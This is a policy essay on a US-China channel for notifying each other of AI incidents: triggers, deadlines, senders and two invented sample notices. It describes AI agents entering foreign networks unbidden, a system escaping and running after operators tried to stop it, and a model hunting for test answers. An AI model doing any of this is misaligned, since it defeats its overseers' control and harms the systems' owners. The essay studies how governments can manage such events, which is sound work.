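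It is better to define reportable incidents by their effects, but governments can set the threshold too high. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. An army's AI agent that entered a rival's radar network by mistake might damage nothing, so it would not meet this definition even though it could start a war. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* sets a lower threshold for stolen model weights, AI help with weapons of mass destruction, and developers losing control of their systems. Governments would escalate these events before anyone had confirmed harm. However, the proposal leaves out military uses of AI, which are the most likely to look like an attack.

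Two triggers would cover most of the events that a rival needs to know about:

- An AI system run from one country has entered, or tried to enter, a computer system in the other without permission, and nobody ordered it to.
- An AI system has escaped onto the public internet and has then broken into a system, copied itself, or kept running after its operators tried to stop it.

The incidents of 2026 provide a rough test of these triggers. The July break-in meets the second trigger even though the victim was American. So does the September escape, because the automatic shutdown failed. If the shutdown had worked, OpenAI would have had to report the escape to the US government, which would not have had to notify China. Kimi K3's search for test answers does not qualify, and neither do the visa forms. If the visa website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, the answer would depend on whether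 filling in a public form counts as entering a system. Negotiators should settle questions like this with examples.

The words "nobody ordered it to" are there because no government will report its own spying. Without them, every intelligence operation that used an AI agent would break the agreement, and both sides would soon stop taking it seriously.

The country where the operator is running the system should send the notice, because only the operator can stop the agents and search the records. Under this rule, the United States, not China, would send the notice if an American firm's test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, caused an incident. When a company in one country rents computers in another, both governments may have to send a notice, but duplicates do little harm.

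Theft of model weights is a harder case. Elmgren and Koh would include theft by third parties, since criminals who steal a powerful model endanger both countries. But a notice that a model has been stolen also gives the rival's spies a reason to look for a copy. The sender could instead warn of the attacks to expect without naming the stolen model.

Beijing may care as much about who applies the triggers as about what they are. According to Huxiu, the two sides had not settled who decides whether a threat to national security is serious, and China objects to one side setting the threshold alone. Triggers based on visible effects ease this problem a little, because a victim can use its own logs to show that an agent tried to get into its systems. But only the sender knows whether its system resisted a shutdown.

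### Who sends the message, and who answers?

Elmgren and Koh would put the American end in the State Department, which already runs the nuclear centre, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On the Chinese side, they prefer the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration as hosts. They want civilian offices because governments tend to cut military contacts first when relations sour. The existing defence telephone link is also far too slow, because setting up a call requires 48 hours' notice.

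Neither Washington nor Beijing has an office that is clearly responsible for notification. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies involved in governing frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for risk-reduction diplomacy. It describes a similar problem in China. The Treasury negotiated the American side of the September agreement, while the Department of War is designing the process for companies' reports. If those reports go only to the Department of War, a State Department duty officer could be as badly informed as the Russian radar crews were in 1995. Beijing might also read a notice drafted by military officials as a military message. Each company report should therefore go to the Department of War and the civilian contact office at the same time.

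Each office needs someone who understands the technology and someone with authority to reply. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends pairing senior officials with technical experts and cites the stalled Geneva talks of 2024 as a reason. The rules could allow a Chinese duty officer to acknowledge a message and pass its technical details to network defenders before leaders in Beijing have agreed on a position.

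Text is safer than speech because interactive deepfakes can hold a conversation in a real person's voice. Shoker and colleagues warned of such deepfakes in 2023, and of a third country exploiting crisis messages between two others. Moscow, for example, would benefit greatly from a forged notice that passed off a Russian attack as an American accident. Both governments should sign messages cryptographically and confirm urgent ones over a second line. In a memo on putting the September agreement into practice, IAPS, the think tank where Elmgren and Koh work, also recommends a standard text template. The line has to keep working when an agent has disrupted ordinary networks. The institute behind the article by Kelly and colleagues has a project called CATALINK to build a resilient system for crisis messages.

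### How fast is fast enough?

California allows 15 days for reporting, about 28 times as long as the agents took to spread through Hugging Face's systems in July. A workable rule would give the company four hours to tell its government after confirming that a trigger applied, and the government another four to tell the rival state. The company's deadline would be demanding but not absurd, since China already gives ordinary network operators four hours to report cybersecurity incidents.

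Even an eight-hour rule would not have helped much in July, because Hugging Face knew of the break-in before OpenAI did. A victim therefore needs a right to ask the other government about an incident, with a deadline for replies like the Vienna Document's 48 hours. The request should include the times and network addresses the victim has seen, and the other government should pass these to its main AI developers within a day. If someone had circulated Hugging Face's evidence to American developers on 16 July, OpenAI might have recognised the stolen credentials before 20 July.

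A government could misuse its right to ask a rival about an intrusion. It might ask about one that it knew to be the work of criminals, hoping to learn which companies were running agents. Requiring evidence with each question would limit this, and the rival could simply answer "ours", "not ours that we can find" or "still searching". Asking also reveals that the government has noticed the intruder, so a government that suspects a foreign spy agency may prefer to keep watching without asking.

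### A sample first notice

In the earlier example, agents that an American company was testing broke into a Chinese logistics firm over a weekend. Suppose the American company confirmed the break-in at 20:00 UTC on a Saturday and told the US government at 23:30. Both the incident and the notice below are invented.

> AI INCIDENT NOTICE 2027-04: FIRST REPORT, PROVISIONAL
>
> Sent at 03:00 UTC on Sunday 7 March 2027. Please acknowledge receipt.
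>
> 1. AI agents run by a company in the United States entered computers belonging to [name of firm], Shenzhen, without permission.
> 2. The first entry we know of was at 02:10 UTC on 6 March, and the last known activity was at 21:15 UTC the same day.
> 3. The company has shut down every agent it has found and is still searching for others.
> 4. The agents used the network addresses and account names in the attached plain-text list. We suggest that the firm block the addresses and reset the accounts.
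> 5. The agents read files on at least three servers. We do not know whether they changed anything.
> 6. The company tells us it did not instruct the agents to do this. We have not confirmed its account, and we are asking our own agencies whether any of them was involved.
> 7. We will send an update by 03:00 UTC on 10 March, even if we have learned nothing new. Our duty officer will take questions at any hour.
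>
> This notice admits no legal fault and does not limit your right to investigate, respond lawfully or claim compensation.

The number and the word "provisional" let the sender correct itself later without seeming to change its story. The sender requests an acknowledgement because Norway did not ask for one in 1995.

Lines 1, 2 and 4 give the firm what it needs to protect itself, and most of that information is already in the firm's logs. The list has account names but no passwords, since anyone who intercepted working passwords could use them. It is plain text because a cautious recipient would refuse to open a program sent by a rival. A company report with only California's four items would contain none of these technical details, so the contact office has to collect them separately.

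Line 3 omits any assurance that the agents are contained, because nobody can know that after seven hours. If the sender gave that assurance and it proved false a week later, the recipient would have reason to doubt the next notice as well as this one. In line 5, the sender also admits not knowing whether the agents changed anything.

Line 6 addresses the question that matters most to Beijing, which is whether an American agency was involved. A duty officer on a Sunday morning has no means of ruling this out, so the line contains no denial. It gives the company's account, attributed to the company, and a promise to check the rest.

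The notice leaves out the company's name because the firm doesn't need it and a leak could lead to a boycott. Beijing might still guess the name, since few companies could be responsible. The notice also omits the model, the building, the cause and how the company found out, because these are the riskiest details to reveal before the repair. It doesn't include an apology, because the wording could start an argument like the one over "very sorry" in 2001. Leaders can express regret separately.

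The final sentence is meant to keep an attacker from gaining immunity by sending the same text after a deliberate break-in. The disclaimer of fault is meant to stop lawyers from holding the message back for a week. The disclaimer need not prevent compensation, as the Belgrade case showed.

### The follow-up after repair

The update due on 10 March might say little. The fuller account should wait until the company has closed the gap.

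> AI INCIDENT NOTICE 2027-04: REPORT AFTER REPAIR
>
> Sent at 14:00 UTC on Monday 29 March 2027. This report replaces earlier ones where they differ.
>
> 1. **Corrections.** The first entry was at 23:40 UTC on 5 March, not 02:10 on 6 March. The agents read files on five servers, not three. We have found no sign that they changed any.
> 2. **Cause.** A mistake in a test made the agents' task impossible. They looked for the answer elsewhere, and a wrong network setting let them reach the internet. Flaws in their training also contributed.
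> 3. **Control.** The company noticed the activity within a day of the first entry and stopped the agents within two hours of noticing.
> 4. **Repair.** The company has corrected the test, the network setting and the training. Outside testers tried to repeat the escape and failed.
> 5. **Responsibility.** [Name], Deputy Secretary of State, states that no US government agency ordered or assisted this activity, or has used what the agents copied.
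> 6. **Data.** The company has sealed its copies of the firm's files and will delete them when the firm asks.
> 7. **Withheld.** We have left out the model's name and design, the details of its training and the method of detection.
> 8. **Next step.** We offer to compare our records with the firm's through the agreed technical body.

The corrections come first because the recipient will look for them. The account of the cause mentions training but doesn't explain it, because leaving training out would repeat the Soviet omission after Chernobyl in 1986, and describing it fully would reveal the company's methods.

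Line 3 gives broad bands, "within a day" and "within two hours", instead of exact times. These are enough to judge the company's control, though an intelligence service would also learn something from them. In line 4, a test by outsiders is better evidence than the company's own promise, which is all OpenAI could offer in August.

A named senior official makes the statement about responsibility, so that someone's reputation will suffer if it is false. The statement also covers use of the files the agents copied, because an intelligence agency might have read them even if the incident was a genuine accident. If the official will not sign the statement, the sender should leave it out, and Beijing will decide for itself what the omission means.

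Line 7 lists what the sender has left out, so the recipient knows the gaps are deliberate. The 2023 workshop raised but did not answer the question of how parties could report accurately while respecting intellectual property. Listing omissions is a modest answer, but it is better than vagueness that looks like a cover-up.

Negotiators could take the headings for such a template from the OECD framework by Perset and colleagues, which lets countries adapt its criteria. According to Burges Salmon's *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting*, the criteria fall into eight groups, which include the system's task and level of autonomy and the steps taken to stop the harm. The sample uses only a few of them. The three criteria about the model itself are useful to a regulator but reveal too much to a rival. China is not an OECD member, so it might prefer to start from ISO/IEC 25870, a draft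 international standard. Garris's *ISO/IEC 25870* describes the standard as a list of data elements for incident reports. It covers only incidents that involve harm, so the two sides would have to add those that don't.

### Secrecy, blame and flooding

Companies will report more freely if they expect their reports to stay private. SB 53 exempts their incident reports from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised yearly summaries. Shoker and colleagues list other methods industries use to protect confidentiality, including encryption, access controls and confidentiality agreements. None of these would stop a rival's intelligence agencies from reading a notice. A realistic rule would let the recipient share technical details with its network defenders at once, but ask it not to publish the notice or cite it in a trade dispute for, say, 60 days.

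Either side might break that promise if the news were useful enough, as Chinese state media showed by celebrating GLM-5.2's part in July. The sender should write every first notice assuming it will appear in the *Global Times*. The sample would embarrass the sender if it were published there, but it would not be ruinous.

A hostile government could also send hundreds of trivial notices to bury a serious one. An honest government could do the same by accident, and the 2023 workshop raised information overload as a risk. Huxiu cites a British organisation's count of 306 cases of AI acting out of control in July 2026, about ten a day. The American nuclear centre handles more messages than that, but they follow fixed formats, while an AI notice takes judgement to interpret. Narrow triggers would keep out most trivial notices. The sender should also mark each notice as urgent or routine, and the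 two sides could discuss any mislabelled notices at their next review.

### Drills, reviews and a neutral body

Elmgren and Koh want the two offices to exchange routine messages to keep the channel working. A daily test message would show that the line works. Drills would show whether staff can respond properly, especially if some take place at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and include a first report that later turns out to be wrong. Rehearsals also expose impractical rules. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* worked through real incidents and found that some legal thresholds, such as a breach of fundamental rights law, were impractical to apply under time pressure.

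Engineers could use some of these sessions to agree on warning signs. In *Ahead of Beijing*, the American researchers Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe presenting such ideas in Shanghai and Beijing in April. One was a method from the Institute for Security and Technology that looks for signs of lost control before a crisis, using the intelligence community's approach to early warning. If both countries watched for similar signs, each would find the other's notices easier to judge.

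A yearly review would be the main protection against false notices. Lonergan (2026) observes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the channel has no means of verification or enforcement. Neither side can therefore punish a lie under the agreement, but each can keep a list of the notices it receives. A single stray American agent in a Chinese ministry's network is a plausible accident. If there were four in a year, all in networks that interest the same American spy agency, they would look like a policy, and Beijing should say so at the review. Godek and Elmgren would include industry and cybersecurity representatives in the subgroups of their proposed dialogue, and these representatives could question technical explanations at such a review.

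A neutral body could help when the two sides dispute a particular case. The 2023 workshop suggested something like the computer emergency response teams that countries already use for cyberattacks. Each side could send the body *hashes*, short codes computed from data, and it could report whether they matched without seeing the data. This works well for a long stolen credential, but it would not hide a network address, because a computer can quickly hash all of the roughly four billion addresses in the older, still common format. The body would therefore need to see some records unhashed, and both governments would have to trust its staff. Elmgren and Koh prefer a bilateral channel, which has fewer parties to coordinate. The neutral body is best kept for follow-ups that both sides ask it to examine, because it would slow down a first notice.

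### Do near-misses belong in the same channel?

States should keep most near-misses off the urgent line. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop at the American standards agency, distinguishes the continual exchange of safety lessons from the formal report of a particular incident. The exchange supports learning and prevention, and information can flow in many directions. A near-miss that had no effects abroad belongs in that exchange because the rival state has no immediate action to take.

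The same two offices could handle both urgent notices and routine summaries, using different forms. Twice a year, each might send the other a short, anonymous summary. It might say, for example, that three systems had escaped their test environments, that operators had stopped them all within an hour, and that one escape had begun with a fault in widely used software. Neither country would trust these summaries much at first, but they would give the staff something to discuss between emergencies and help engineers fix faults that both countries share. The summaries should be voluntary and cover only faults that the reporting country has already repaired.

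Two kinds of near-miss still deserve an urgent message. One is an unfixed flaw in software the rival also uses, if a delay would leave its hospitals or power stations open to attack. The other is an event the rival may already have seen and misread, such as an agent's failed attempt to enter a ministry's network. Such an attempt meets the first trigger even if it did no harm.

The Chinese cargo ship is a harder case. No AI system entered a Chinese network, and an analyst caught the mistake in time, so neither trigger applies. Yet armed Americans nearly boarded a Chinese ship because a chatbot had invented its cargo. If the crew had noticed the aircraft or a Chinese satellite had detected them, Washington should have explained their presence at once through the military channel. If nobody had noticed, it would have been better to raise the incident later, in a private meeting between the two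 militaries, once the Americans could say what they had changed in how their analysts use AI.
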